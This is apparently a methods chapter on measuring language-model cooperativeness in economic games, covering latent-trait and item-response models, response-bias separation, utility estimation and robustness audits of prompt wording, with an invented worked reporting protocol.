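The two columns correlate at −0.61, but with five models the interval runs from −0.97 to 0.59. GPT-5 Mini almost never cooperated in the games, yet it recommended the generous option as often as any of the other four. It may have treated the games as problems with a correct answer and the situations as requests for moral advice. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most cooperative of the five in the games, while two OpenAI models tied for most cooperative in the situations.

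## Fitting a latent trait

A raw cooperation rate counts every answer equally. Giving up nine points to cooperate counts no more than giving up one, and a language model that always picks the first option can get the same rate as one that responds to the payoffs. A *latent-trait model* is a statistical model that explains each answer by an unobserved trait of the subject and by properties of the question. If the trait is cooperativeness, those properties might include how many points the subject gives up by cooperating and the position of the cooperative option. A latent-trait model also predicts answers to questions the subject hasn't faced, so new data can contradict it.

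The simplest kind is the one-factor model, which starts from the correlations between games:

standardized score in a game = loading × trait + a part specific to that game

The *loading* measures how strongly a game reflects the trait. If the game-specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two games is the product of their loadings. In an invented example, public goods and dictator scores correlate at 0.48, public goods and trust scores at 0.40, and dictator and trust scores at 0.30. Loadings of 0.8 for public goods, 0.6 for dictator and 0.5 for trust reproduce all three correlations. The trait would then account for 64% of the variance in public goods scores and 25% of the variance in trust scores.

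That perfect fit is not evidence for the trait, because three loadings can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations. With a fourth game, four loadings must reproduce six correlations, so the statistical model could fail to fit. Factor models also need data from many language models, because they use only the differences between language models. The three approaches below can estimate something about a single language model, because the researcher varies the questions in a planned way.

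### Separating cooperativeness from response bias

A *response bias* is a habit of choosing by position, label or scale end, whatever the content. Shuffling the options averages such a habit out but doesn't measure it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, estimate the trait and the bias together. Their equation for one answer is

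x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ is the subject's trait, b is its response bias and ε is noise. The *keying* k is +1 if a high answer indicates more of the trait and −1 if it indicates less. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" has k = +1 and "I keep my cool" has k = −1. The trait moves the answers to these two statements in opposite directions, while a habit of agreeing moves them in the same direction.

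In a two-option game, x can be the share of runs in which the model picks the first-listed option, with a midpoint of 0.5. The keying is +1 when the cooperative option comes first and −1 when it comes second. In an invented example, a model cooperates in 90% of runs when the cooperative option is first and in 50% when it is second. It therefore picks the first-listed option in 90% and 50% of runs. Leaving out noise, the equation gives

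0.9 = θ + b

0.5 = 1 − θ + b

Half the difference between the two answers gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

θ = 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.70

b = (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 − 0.5 = 0.20

A researcher working with cooperation rates has to swap the two formulas, so that the model's tendency to cooperate is half the sum of 90 and 50, or 70%, and its position effect is half the difference, or 20 percentage points.

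A preference for one letter needs its own comparison. Combining both orders with both letter assignments gives four cooperation rates. The letter effect is half the difference between the average rates under the two assignments.

The equation adds percentage points, which can give impossible rates near 0% and 100%. A model with a tendency of 95% and a position effect of 20 points would have to cooperate in 115% of runs. One remedy is to use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of cooperating, where the odds are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of not cooperating. In the example, the rates of 90% and 50% correspond to odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. Halfway between them on the logarithmic scale is 3 to 1, so the estimated tendency becomes 75% instead of 70%.

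Meyer and colleagues applied their equation to 56 language models, 46 of them openly downloadable and ten proprietary. They used 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five came from a 300-question personality questionnaire and 24 from a set of risk questionnaires and gambling tasks. Large groups of people had already answered the same questions, including 20,993 who took the personality questionnaire.

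To find out what caused the differences between subjects, the researchers correlated each subject's average answers to the two kinds of question. The correlation is negative if subjects differ mostly in the trait and positive if they differ mostly in bias, and the share of variance due to bias is (1 + correlation) / 2. For the five personality traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from 0.61 to 0.81 in language models. Bias therefore accounted for 9 to 16% of the variance between people and 81 to 90% of the variance between models. Without the five models that gave the same answer to all 300 questions, the share for models would still be about 78 to 87%.

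These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that bias determines 85% of any one answer. The models also clustered near the midpoint of every trait, and bias accounts for a large share of the differences when the trait itself varies little. A researcher can easily run the same check on games by correlating the models' cooperation rates under the two option orders. With cooperation rates the sign reverses, so the share due to bias is (1 − correlation) / 2.

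Keying also predicted how reliable an instrument appeared to be. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reversed questions correlated with the average correlation between a scale's questions at −0.95 in the models and −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reversed questions, the models' answers to different questions correlated at 0.61 on average. Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability coefficient based on these correlations, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would usually take to indicate a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the correlations were about zero and alpha was as low as −0.52.

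The equation explains why. Researchers flip the answers to reversed questions before they compare them. The trait then pushes all the answers the same way, but the bias does so only for questions with the same keying. If a share p of the questions in a long instrument is reversed,

average covariance between questions = trait variance + (1 − 2p)² × bias variance

With no reversed questions, all of the bias variance looks like consistency. With a quarter reversed, a quarter of it does, and with half reversed, none does. In a short balanced instrument the bias term is slightly negative, so alpha can fall below zero. Similarly, if a researcher always lists the cooperative option first in games, a generalizability study will count a preference for first options as a lasting difference in cooperativeness.

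The result held for small and large models and for all ten prompting methods Meyer and colleagues tried. Reversing the order of the answer scale for every question didn't help, because that leaves the keying unbalanced. Reversing it for only half the questions might help, but they didn't test this.

The study covered personality and risk, not cooperation, so its percentages don't carry over to games. The proprietary models also showed less bias, averaging 0.23 on the paper's summary index, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. But there were only ten proprietary models, and they answered the risk questions without reasoning. Bias was larger for the risk instruments (0.51) than for personality (0.30). This should concern game researchers, because gambling tasks are closer to economic games than personality statements are.

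Meyer and colleagues point out that balanced keying doesn't separate the trait from a habit of giving the socially approved answer, because the approved answer changes sides when the keying does. A model that always gives the cooperative textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma would therefore get a high estimate for cooperative tendency and no position effect.

### Placing subjects and games on one scale

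*Item response theory*, which psychologists use for ability tests, describes how the chance of a correct answer depends on a person's ability and the difficulty of the question, or item. The standard curve is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − d)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the ability, d is the difficulty and a is the *discrimination*, which sets how steeply the curve rises. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

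A researcher can apply this to games by counting cooperation as success and treating d as the difficulty of cooperating. With a = 1, a subject at θ = 1 has a 73% chance of cooperating in a game of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1 and 12% at difficulty 3. The researcher can then compare models that played different games. A model that cooperated half the time in hard games gets a higher θ than one that cooperated half the time in easy ones.

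The standard curve always rises, so more of the trait always means more success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this doesn't suit propensities, which are systematic tendencies in behaviour. An agent that negotiates for a firm can lose the deal by being too uncooperative or give away the firm's money by being too cooperative. In their version, success means choosing the option that serves the stated goal, and each item has a range of suitable tendencies, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u:

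P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

The first curve penalizes too little of the tendency and the second too much. Without an adjustment, a subject in the exact middle of a narrow range would still fail often. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore make the curves steeper when the range is narrow and rescale the result. With r as half the width of the range,

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

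The probability is then exactly 1 in the middle of the range and close to 0.5 at its limits. If one limit moves to infinity, the formula becomes the standard curve.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, give an item that shows how this works for cooperativeness. The goal is to complete the subject's own batch of 50 files efficiently. It can process only 10 files to avoid a partnership, process exactly 50, or process 90 to clear a partner's queue and risk slowing itself down. The correct choice is 50, and the suitable range is −2 to +1 on a scale from −3 (extreme refusal to cooperate) to +3 (extreme over-cooperation). With a = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

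| Subject's position | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing 50 files | 14% | 55% | 95% | 95% | 55% | 14% | 2% |

To estimate a subject's θ, the researcher records which items it got right and finds the value that makes this pattern most probable. Suppose a subject refuses to co-sign a partner's failed audit (upper limit +2) but gives up its best shift to please a partner (upper limit 0). Its θ is probably between 0 and +2.

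In ordinary item response theory, researchers estimate item difficulties from many test takers' answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead have GPT-4.1 read each item and assign its range using a written description of every level. A researcher can therefore place one language model on the scale without testing any others, which avoids the shortage of independent models that limits correlations and variance components. But the estimate depends on GPT-4.1's judgement of the items.

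They tested the method on four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Twelve language models answered about 250 items for each propensity under seven system prompts, each of which told them to show the propensity at a level from −3 to +3. For most combinations of model and propensity, the instructed level and the estimated position correlated at 0.9 or more. Exceptions included Nemo on extraversion, where the correlation was 0.12.

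They also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a language model gets wrong. A classifier received ratings of how strongly each question called on 18 capabilities, with or without ratings of the question's propensity ranges. Adding ratings for the propensity to answer beyond one's knowledge improved the classifier's score by about 0.02, to 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On six ordinary benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the classifier hadn't been trained on questions from the test benchmark, and close to zero when it had. These gains are small. The classifier's inputs describe the questions, not the language models, so the test doesn't show that a model's estimated position predicts its later behaviour.

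### A cooperativeness scale

Romero and colleagues' battery, released in October 2026, extends the method to 28 propensities, including the cooperativeness scale above. Each of its 420 cooperativeness items has one option that serves the goal, one that is too cooperative or too uncooperative, and one that is wrong for another reason. GPT-4o wrote the items to fit a chosen range, and GPT-5.1 then rated them without seeing that range.

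The two ranges matched exactly for 62.1% of the cooperativeness items, the best result among the battery's 420-item sets, and were within one level at both ends for 97.1%. The second figure is weak evidence of agreement, because a rater could reach 100% by recognizing only whether an item tests for too little or too much cooperation. Each of those groups has three possible ranges, and the middle one is within one level of the other two. A rater that always gave the middle range of the correct group would be exactly right on a third of the items, so 62.1% is clearly better. But it shows only that two language models from one company read the same description in similar ways. Romero and colleagues note that the comparison doesn't estimate any system's propensity, so nobody knows yet whether the items separate cooperative language models from uncooperative ones.

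Level 0 on the scale describes a "strategic collaborator", who cooperates exactly when doing so serves the stated goal. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where the goal is to maximize one's own points, a subject at level 0 defects. The positive half of the scale measures willingness to accept a loss so that others benefit, while the negative half measures avoidance of joint work even when it would help the subject. Few studies of economic games look for such avoidance. Since every item states a goal, a score near 0 may also reflect obedience to instructions.

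None of the 420 items has a limit on both sides, so the set doesn't test the two-sided part of the formula. The stored ranges use −3 or +3 to mark a side without a limit, but the correct value in the formula is infinity. If a researcher enters −3 or +3 instead, the formula gives a subject at the end of the scale only about a 50% chance on an item that should be easy for it.

### Estimating a utility function

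Economists often describe a person's preferences with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a value. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate one from a language model's choices in games. Leaving out a term for effects on the environment, their function is equivalent to

value = (1 − α) × own payoff + α × partner's payoff − ρ × gap between the payoffs

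The weight α measures altruism and ρ measures dislike of inequality. A negative ρ would mean that the subject likes unequal outcomes.

The two weights can lead to different kinds of cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, let mutual cooperation pay 3 each, mutual defection 1 each, and defecting alone 5 against 0. These are the values of each move for an altruistic subject and for one that dislikes inequality:

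| Partner's move | Subject's move | Altruistic (α = 0.5, ρ = 0) | Dislikes inequality (α = 0, ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |

Both subjects do best by cooperating with a cooperator, but only the altruistic one also does best by cooperating with a defector. We therefore can't distinguish them by their cooperation rates against cooperative partners.

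Subjects don't always choose the option with the highest value, so Abels and colleagues add a rule for imperfect choice. With two options it is

P(cooperate) = σ(β × (value of cooperating − value of defecting))

where β is the *precision*. At β = 0 the subject chooses at random, and at higher values it picks the better option more reliably. In the table, the difference is 0.5 when the partner cooperates, so with β = 4 both subjects cooperate in 88% of runs.

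This is the standard item response curve in another form. When the partner cooperates in this game, the difference in value is 5 × (α + ρ − 0.4), so α + ρ is the trait and 0.4 is the difficulty. The difficulty follows from the payoffs, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate it or ask a rater.

Models of longer games need more parameters. Abels and colleagues include parameters for how much the subject discounts future rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it chooses at random. They estimate these together with the preferences, because a low contribution could come from a low weight on the partner's payoff or from poor planning.

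They ran three openly downloadable models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in three games of one to five rounds: a public goods game, a game in which players lose money if their joint contributions fall short, and a game about a shared resource that can collapse. The partner was a program, and the prompt included its rule. Each model played 500 versions of every game, both without an assigned character and as each of 24 characters with different priorities, such as caring only about its own payoff or only about the environment.

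To test transfer, the researchers estimated all the parameters in one game and used them unchanged to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of an imaginary player that followed the assigned priorities and almost never made a mistake. The transferred parameters usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately, and always did so when the target was the game with joint losses. Where they were less accurate, the difference was small. In every comparison, they also better predicted how choices were spread across the possible actions.

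The imaginary player gives almost no chance to any action except its favourite, so it is an easy benchmark to beat on probabilities. Transfer also worked less well for outcomes than for actions. Every transfer from the shared-resource game to the public goods game predicted the overall outcomes (payoffs, inequality and environmental effects) less accurately than the benchmark did. Characters told to care only about the environment were meant to have an environmental weight of 1, but their estimated weights were 0.99 in the game with joint losses, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

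The transfer results mostly concern the assigned characters, whose priorities differed as much as possible. If a prompt tells a model to care only about its partner, a high altruism estimate in two games shows that the model followed the prompt both times. This helps a buyer who plans to write such a prompt, but it doesn't show that language models differ in cooperativeness by default.

Without an assigned character, all three models had an estimated altruism close to zero in every game. In 15 separate choice tasks, such as dividing tokens with a passive recipient, the same models weighted their own and the other person's payoff about equally. Parameters estimated from these tasks predicted that the models would take less for themselves in the final rounds of all three games than they did. Planning ahead can't explain this difference, since nothing follows the final round. The models were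 consistently selfish across the games, but a researcher who used only the choice tasks would have called them altruistic.

### Assumptions and misfit

| Approach | Main assumption | A sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trait plus bias | A model's position effect is the same in every game | The effect changes size or direction between games |
| Standard item response curve | The same games are hard for every model | Some models cooperate more in games that are hard for others |
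| Two-sided curve | The rated ranges are right, and nothing else affects success | Subjects fail items in the middle of their range |
| Utility function | The subject values only the listed outcomes | Estimates from different games disagree |

With one game and two option orders, the trait-plus-bias equation has two unknowns and two cooperation rates, so it always fits. Adding a second game makes the equation testable. If the model from the earlier example cooperated in 60% of the second game's runs with the cooperative option first and 80% with it second, the position effect would be −10 points in that game and +20 in the first, which a single bias per model can't explain.

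In Pal and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation after a partner's defection fell and then rose again as the cost of cooperating increased. A standard item response curve that used this cost as the difficulty would fit Llama badly, because no single position on the scale produces that pattern.

Sometimes the data are too uninformative to estimate a model's position. For OpenAI's o1, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues got an estimate of −13.68, with an uncertainty of ±393, on a scale that runs from −3 to +3. The same problem arises in games when a model makes the same choice every time. If it always defects, every very low position fits equally well, so a researcher can report only an upper limit.

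A good fit can have explanations other than a lasting trait. Different parameters can lead to the same predictions. If the partner always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma above, only the sum of α and ρ matters, so the altruistic subject's parameters fit the data as well as those of the subject that dislikes inequality. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that even their full method isn't guaranteed to separate preferences uniquely from imperfect decisions. They also used only one description of each game, so if the wording nudged a model towards selfishness, the effect would appear in the estimates as a preference.

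A prompt can also set the position that a researcher estimates. Estimates from the two-sided curve matched the instructed levels well, which supports using it for measurement, but those positions lasted only while the system prompt was in place.

A stronger test would estimate a language model's position on the latent trait from some games and wordings, then predict its choices in others. To count as evidence of a trait, the predictions should beat both the model's own average cooperation rate and the average of all models in the new game. The first comparison shows whether the latent trait adds anything to a raw score, and the second shows whether differences between models carry over to new games. The test should use models with no assigned character, and enough independent ones for the trait to vary. None of these four papers reports such a test for cooperativeness.

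## Reporting a distribution instead of a single run

Published cooperation rates for language models usually come from one version of the prompt. Changing the wording, opponent or game can shift the rate by tens of percentage points, so a range of results from many reasonable versions of the test is more informative. Researchers have proposed several protocols for producing and reporting such a range.

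### Early protocols

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*. Ten copies of GPT-3.5 played eight games together, including a public goods game and the diner's dilemma, in which diners split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. The researchers ran every game five times, repeated the games at six temperatures, and tried five prompt templates, the original and four rewrites by GPT-4.

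Temperature mattered little in most games, but the template mattered a lot in three of them. In the diner's dilemma, scores on a scale from 0 to 100 had a spread of 2.8 points across runs and 23.7 across templates. In the public goods game, the figures were 8.1 and 11.5. (The paper calls the template figures variances, but they are probably standard deviations, like the others.) Huang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that GPT-3.5 is robust to changes of prompt. Their scoring also rewards equilibrium play, so a model that never contributes to the common fund gets 100 in the public goods game, where a higher score means less cooperation.

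Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed twelve published experiments and found that they differed in temperature, answer format and much else. Only four reported how many answers were invalid. The researchers recommend eight tactics:

1. Use the default temperature and fix the random seed, the number that determines the random draws.
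2. Don't assign a persona unless the research requires one.
3. Choose the number of runs with a power analysis, which calculates how many are needed to detect a difference of a given size.
4. State a payment rule, as in experiments with people.
5. Include examples and comprehension questions, especially for complex tasks.
6. Ask a series of questions one at a time in a continuing conversation.
7. Let the model answer freely instead of choosing from a list.
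8. Report the share of invalid answers.

They tested some of these on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models, with 100 valid answers per condition. The tasks were the dictator game, both roles in the ultimatum game, the public goods game and a gambling task. Replacing free answers with a list of 21 options significantly changed the average choice in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task. Assigning a persona did so in 100 of 280 comparisons. These counts don't measure the size of the changes, and when a model always gives the same answer, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant.

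The tactics make experiments easier to repeat and compare. But they fix each choice at one setting, so they can't show how much the result depends on that choice. If the answer format changes more than half of the results, and every laboratory is required to use free-form answers, the laboratories will agree only about free-form answers. The power analysis has the same limit, because it covers only chance variation between runs of one prompt. A researcher who fixes the seed should also use a different seed for each run, since reusing one tends to reproduce the same answer.

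### The robustness audit

A *robustness audit* tests whether an experiment's conclusion holds when its arbitrary design choices are changed in planned ways. Four researchers at the University of Southern California proposed a procedure for such audits in two papers. In May 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues argued in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that a claim should be no stronger than the audit behind it, and illustrated this with two simulations. In October 2026, they reported fuller measurements from the same two settings in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. The papers aren't independent evidence, because the 76-point effect in the first and the 75.2-point effect in the second describe the same comparison. Only the October paper corrects its significance tests for the number of comparisons.

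One of the simulations is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player defects alone. Each model played copies of itself and four fixed opponents: tit-for-tat, a random player, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Every condition had 30 runs, and the run was the unit of analysis. The researchers changed three things, one at a time:

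- Persona format. The player was a strategic participant out to maximize its long-term payoff. The description was a prose paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.
- Framing. The rules used standard game-theory terms, moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or the language of risk.
- History. The record of earlier rounds was a table or a series of sentences, with or without summary statistics.

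The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions when a model played a copy of itself. An asterisk marks differences that weren't statistically significant.

| Model | Persona format | Framing | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0* | 13.8* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0* |

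GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bulleted one. The 95% interval for the drop is 62.0 to 88.3 percentage points. With the table, its rate returned to about 97%.

The persona versions differ in wording as well as format. The prose ends with "while staying competitive", whereas the list and the table each have a separate instruction to stay strategic and competitive. Gemini's rates with the list and the table were within 0.3 points of each other and about 36 points below its rate with the prose, as we'd expect if the separate instruction mattered and the layout didn't. For GPT-5.2, the list and the table produced rates 74 points apart despite sharing most of their words, so layout probably did matter. Because the experiment used only one text per format, it can't show that bulleted lists in general make models less cooperative.

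The published numbers also imply a wording effect that the researchers didn't set out to test. In the persona experiment, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose persona. In the framing experiment, it had the same persona, and moral terms raised its cooperation by 19.3 points over standard terms. A rate can't exceed 100%, so its rate with standard terms was at most 80.7%. The most likely cause of the difference is the text around the persona. The basic prompt asks for "a reasonable action", while the standard framing tells the player to maximize its total points.

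### Sensitivity when models play each other

Ye and colleagues also measured whether the effect of a change grows when models play each other. For each pair of prompt versions, they calculated:

sensitivity against fixed opponents = average, over the four opponents, of the absolute change in cooperation rate

sensitivity against a copy = absolute change in cooperation rate when the model plays itself

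gap = sensitivity against a copy − sensitivity against fixed opponents

They call a positive gap amplification and a negative gap attenuation. Each entry below gives the sensitivity against fixed opponents, then against a copy, with the gap in parentheses. An asterisk means the 95% interval for the gap includes zero.

| Persona versions | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
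|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose and list | 0.271, 0.752 (+0.481) | 0.315, 0.777 (+0.462) | 0.070, 0.357 (+0.287) | 0.101, 0.013 (−0.087) |
| Prose and table | 0.589, 0.012 (−0.578) | 0.429, 0.143 (−0.286) | 0.074, 0.360 (+0.286) | 0.055, 0.077 (+0.022*) |
| List and table | 0.318, 0.740 (+0.422) | 0.244, 0.633 (+0.389) | 0.004, 0.003 (−0.001*) | 0.054, 0.063 (+0.009*) |

Interaction between players can amplify a small change in behavior. Suppose a player always cooperates until a new persona makes it defect at random in 5% of rounds. Against an opponent that always cooperates, its cooperation rate falls from 100% to 95%. Against a copy with the same persona, if the first defection by either player ends cooperation for both, its expected rate over ten rounds is about 63%, a drop of 37 points instead of 5.

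Differences between prompts can shrink when a model plays a copy of itself, because the copies may cooperate from the start and never find out how the other would respond to a defection. In Ye and colleagues' May paper, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round with the table than with the prose when its opponent always cooperated. A player can earn only 3 or 5 points a round against that opponent, so GPT-5.2 must have defected in every round with the table and cooperated in every round with the prose. It cooperated at nearly the same rate with both when it played a copy, so a researcher who tested only copies would have missed the difference.

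However, the gap doesn't measure interaction alone. When copies play each other, both players receive the new persona, whereas only one does against a fixed opponent. The prompt also describes a fixed opponent as following an unknown fixed policy, but describes a copy as a model with the same prompt framing, which may itself be a reason to expect cooperation. Using the same description of the opponent in both settings would remove this second difference.

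### The audit steps

Ye and colleagues set out the audit in five steps:

1. State the claim, what it will be used for and how far it is meant to generalize. Say what has to stay the same for the claim to survive, such as the direction of an effect or its size within a stated tolerance.
2. List the possible changes. Classify each as a change to the simulation itself (such as the model or the rules of interaction) or to how the prompt presents it. Also decide whether it is *context-relevant*, meaning that human studies or social theory give it a meaningful counterpart in the phenomenon being modelled.
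3. Choose the changes and register them before seeing any results, along with the models, the number of runs, the criterion for survival and the choices left untested.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect, and whether the claim met the criterion. Statistical significance alone doesn't settle that.
5. Give a verdict. A claim is *robust* if it meets the criterion under every change tested, with enough coverage and precision. It is *scope-limited* if it holds only in some of the context-relevant conditions, and *implementation-sensitive* if changes that shouldn't matter substantially alter it. Otherwise the verdict is *inconclusive*.

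The audit should be stricter for stronger claims. In the May paper, Ye and colleagues distinguish exploratory work, claims about why something happens, and claims meant to guide policy. They advise researchers to pick changes that are relevant to the claimed mechanism, test several alternatives of each kind instead of two, and include several model families before generalizing about models.

Applied to GPT-5.2, the audit classifies the claim that the models cooperate stably as "implementation-sensitive". Researchers need to set a tolerance in advance. Ye and colleagues hadn't set one, so they can't say whether the 6.2-point effect of the history format matters.

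Their second simulation illustrates the same point. In it, 100 model-driven users discuss AI regulation on a fixed social network, and the outcome measured is how much they interact with others who share their views. The May paper rates the claim that such a simulation produces echo chambers as scope-limited, while the October paper rates it as inconclusive for lack of a stated criterion. Some effects also changed between the papers. In May, showing GPT-5.2 users ten posts instead of five significantly increased clustering by opinion, while making users active more often had no significant effect. In October, the first change had almost no effect and the second had a significant one. The reason isn't clear, but audit results evidently need replication too.

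### A worked protocol

This example adapts the audit to cooperativeness, and all its numbers are invented. It uses eight models, six games, ten wordings and ten runs of each combination, or 4,800 plays. Each game is one-shot and offers one cooperative and one selfish option. A decision study might favour a different split between games and wordings.

The claim to test is that model A cooperates more often than model B in one-shot games with a stranger when the prompt gives no goal. The researcher decides in advance that A must outscore B in at least nine of the ten wordings. If the models were equally cooperative and chance decided which scored higher on each wording, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

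The researcher lists the arbitrary choices in the prompt: four pairs of action labels, two option orders, three layouts (prose, list and table), four everyday settings and two answer formats. Together these make 192 possible wordings. The partner's relationship to the player and the stated goal stay fixed, because a sensible player might respond to them. The researcher can vary them in a separate test.

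The researcher draws ten of the 192 wordings at random, with the cooperative option first in five of them, and gives every model the same ten in every game. Before the test begins, someone who hasn't seen the original text reconstructs the payoffs from each version. Ye and colleagues changed one choice at a time from a fixed baseline, which is better for finding out which choice matters. Random combinations are better for estimating how much the results vary overall, and they include cases where two choices have an effect only together.

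Each play starts from a fresh context, and the researcher alternates among the eight models in random order. The researcher saves the full prompt and answer, the model version, the settings and the time. A comprehension question at the end of each play tests whether the model read the payoffs correctly.

**Report.** Each model now has 60 plays per wording. These are the cooperation rates, in per cent, averaged over the six games:

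| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 71 | 30 | 82 | 67 | 58 | 78 | 41 | 69 | 62 | 74 |
| Model B | 70 | 46 | 61 | 59 | 52 | 66 | 49 | 55 | 64 | 57 |

A researcher who had used only wording 3 would have reported that A leads by 21 points. With only wording 2, B would have led by 16. The full report needs these figures:

| | Model A | Model B |
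|---|---|---|
| Median across wordings | 68% | 58% |
| 5th to 95th percentile across wordings | 35 to 80% | 47 to 68% |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | 6 of 600 (1%) | 72 of 600 (12%) |
| Average rate if all of those count as defection | 63% | 51% |
| Average rate if all of those count as cooperation | 64% | 63% |

Model A outscores model B in seven of the ten wordings, which falls short of the 90% criterion. But with only ten wordings, the 95% interval for the true share of wordings in which A leads runs from 35% to 93%, so the result is inconclusive. If A had led in 28 of 40 wordings, the interval would be about 53% to 83%, and the researcher could reject the claim that A leads in at least 90% of wordings.

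Some of the spread in these tables is noise between runs. With 60 plays per wording, chance alone gives each rate a standard deviation of up to about 7 points. Model B's rates have a standard deviation of 7.6, so the wording may hardly affect them. Model A's rates have a standard deviation of 16.4, most of which must come from the wording. With this much noise between runs, the one-point lead in wording 1 is almost no evidence of a real difference between the models.

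Ten wordings also give a poor estimate of the extremes. A random set of ten has only a 40% chance of including at least one from the lowest 5% of all possible wordings, and it takes 59 to raise that chance to 95%. A researcher worried about rare failures should therefore use many more wordings, even if that allows only one or two runs of each. With ten, it is safer to publish every wording's result alongside the percentiles.

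The refusals also affect the comparison. Model B's average rate among its usable answers is 58%, but counting every refusal as cooperation would raise it to 63%, about the same as A's. The researcher should also list refusals by wording and game, since a single off-putting story may account for most of them. In their own experiments, Ye and colleagues count an answer as a defection if their program can't read it after one retry, so a prompt format that produced more unreadable answers would make a model look less cooperative.

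Averages over six games can hide reversals, so the report should repeat the comparison for each game. Model A might lead in nine of ten wordings of the public goods game but only three of ten wordings of the trust game. The report should also compare every pair of models, which makes 28 pairs for eight models. Even if all eight were equally cooperative, chance alone would give one model a lead in nine or ten of the ten wordings in about 0.6 pairs on average. A researcher who picks out the most striking pair after seeing the results should say so.

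In the text of a paper, the result could read: "Across ten wordings of six one-shot games, with ten runs each, model A cooperated in a median of 68% of plays (5th to 95th percentile: 35 to 80%) and model B in 58% (47 to 68%). Model A cooperated more often than model B in seven of the ten wordings. Model A refused 1% of the time and model B 12%. We did not vary the goal, the partner, the language or the system prompt."

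### Cost

Ye and colleagues concede that auditing every choice for every model is impossible. They argue that exploratory work needs only a light audit, that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to distort their claim, and that a list of untested choices is useful in itself.

For one-shot games, computing costs are a weak reason not to report a distribution. At the prices Han and colleagues reported for their ten-round games, 600 short answers would cost a dollar or less per model, though long reasoning would cost more. Repeated games need many more requests. The prisoner's dilemma audit used ten prompt versions, which comes to as many as 18,000 answers per model if each version had its own runs. Writing varied wordings and checking their payoffs usually costs more than the computing. Shared collections of tested wordings, which Ye and colleagues call for, would spread that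 cost across many studies.

### Which changes count as irrelevant

The verdict depends heavily on how the researcher classifies each change. If a model stops cooperating when the text mentions a bonus, a researcher who considers that detail irrelevant will judge the claim implementation-sensitive, while one who considers it relevant will judge it only scope-limited. A scope-limited claim is easier to publish, so researchers may be tempted to reclassify a change after seeing the results.

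The audit recommends that researchers justify each classification and register it in advance. This stops them from changing a classification after seeing the results, but the original classification may still be wrong. In the social-network simulation, for instance, Ye and colleagues treat how often users are active as irrelevant, although real networks differ in this way. People who haven't seen the results could classify each change independently, and the report could show how the verdict differs if disputed changes are moved to the other group.

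Moral wording, such as calling one option "exploit", leaves the payoffs unchanged but indicates how others may judge the choice, and a sensible person might act on that. Ye and colleagues therefore treat framing as context-relevant, so GPT-5.2's 19.3-point response limits the claim to particular framings instead of refuting it. This seems right for moral terms. The risk framing, however, misleadingly describes defection as the riskier choice, when its worst payoff in a round is 1 point, compared with 0 for cooperating. A model that responds to this framing may simply believe the description, so the result shouldn't count for or against a stable tendency.

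### Wide and narrow distributions

A wide distribution doesn't always mean the model is unstable, because a story can suggest things the researcher didn't intend even when the partner and the goal are held fixed. If wordings 2 and 7, where model A's rates are low, share a setting, the researcher should reread the text before concluding that the model is unstable, then test that setting with a new layout and new labels.

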